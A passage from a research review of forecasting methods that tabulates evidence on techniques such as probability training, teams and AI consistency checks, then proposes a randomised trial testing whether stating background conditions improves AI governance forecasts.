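| Probability training, combined with scenario training from the second year | Randomised trials over four years | None known | Brier score 6–12% lower |
| Scenario training with the 100% rule | Randomised trial in one year | None known | 11% lower for individuals; weaker than probability training in the full sample |
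| Imagining scenarios freely | Tetlock's experiments with experts | None known | Total for Canada rose to 158%; accuracy fell |
| Using reference classes | Correlation in one year | None known | Best scores of ten principles; cause unproven |
| Working in teams | Randomised trials over two years | One workshop, not yet scored | 17–38% lower for untrained people in the second year |
| Splitting a question into parts | Not tested separately in the tournament | None known | Unknown |
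| Checking related answers for consistency | AI test by Yuan and colleagues | None known | 9.3% better |
| Bayesian network instead of a weighted crowd | 303 questions | None known | Worse, with an AUC of 0.940 against 0.985 |
| Supplying past events | Search helps AI forecasters, according to Lee and colleagues | GPS-Bench | Balanced accuracy up from 0.80 to 0.89 on passage, inflated by leakage |
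| Supplying the true future scenario | 114 cases on prices, currencies and polls | None known | Squared error 7–15% lower, using information a forecaster wouldn't have |
| Stating background conditions and branching | No direct test known | No direct test known | Unknown |

### The missing trial of background conditions

None of the experiments above directly tested the background-conditions step, which would require comparing forecasts of the same AI governance questions made with and without it. In the 2025 workshop on government-led AI, every participant received the same condition, and their estimates moved little. The 2023 Metaculus workshop also had no comparison group that forecast policies without conditions.

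The Good Judgment tournament included some conditional questions, but Mellers and colleagues scored them together with the rest, and Martin left them out. Even separate scores would not have shown whether stating conditions first improves accuracy, because the project randomised people's training and not this step.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports that some hypothetical events, such as Iran getting a nuclear bomb before 2022, increased experts' advantage, while others, such as a nuclear war before 2022, eliminated it. These events seem to be changes to the outcomes used for scoring, not conditions that the forecasters considered, because the research began in 1988, with an extension in 1997. If so, the study does not test whether stating conditions improves accuracy, but it does illustrate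 that one event can decide which group of forecasters looks better.

An organiser could run the missing trial by randomly assigning forecasters to three groups. The first would forecast directly. The second would list background conditions before forecasting. The third would also give each branch a probability, forecast within it and combine the results. All three would need the same briefing and the same amount of time, because otherwise extra facts or effort could explain any difference in accuracy.

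If branching improved scores by 0.02, about as much as the first-year training did, the trial would need roughly 200 independent questions to detect the difference under the assumptions in the previous section. AI systems could supply the forecasts easily, since the same system can answer every question both ways in separate sessions. But organisers would have to wait for the questions to resolve, and they would need to choose questions whose answers vary widely between branches, since forecasts about unlikely treaties leave little room for improvement. A null result might also mean only that current AI systems are bad at handling conditions.
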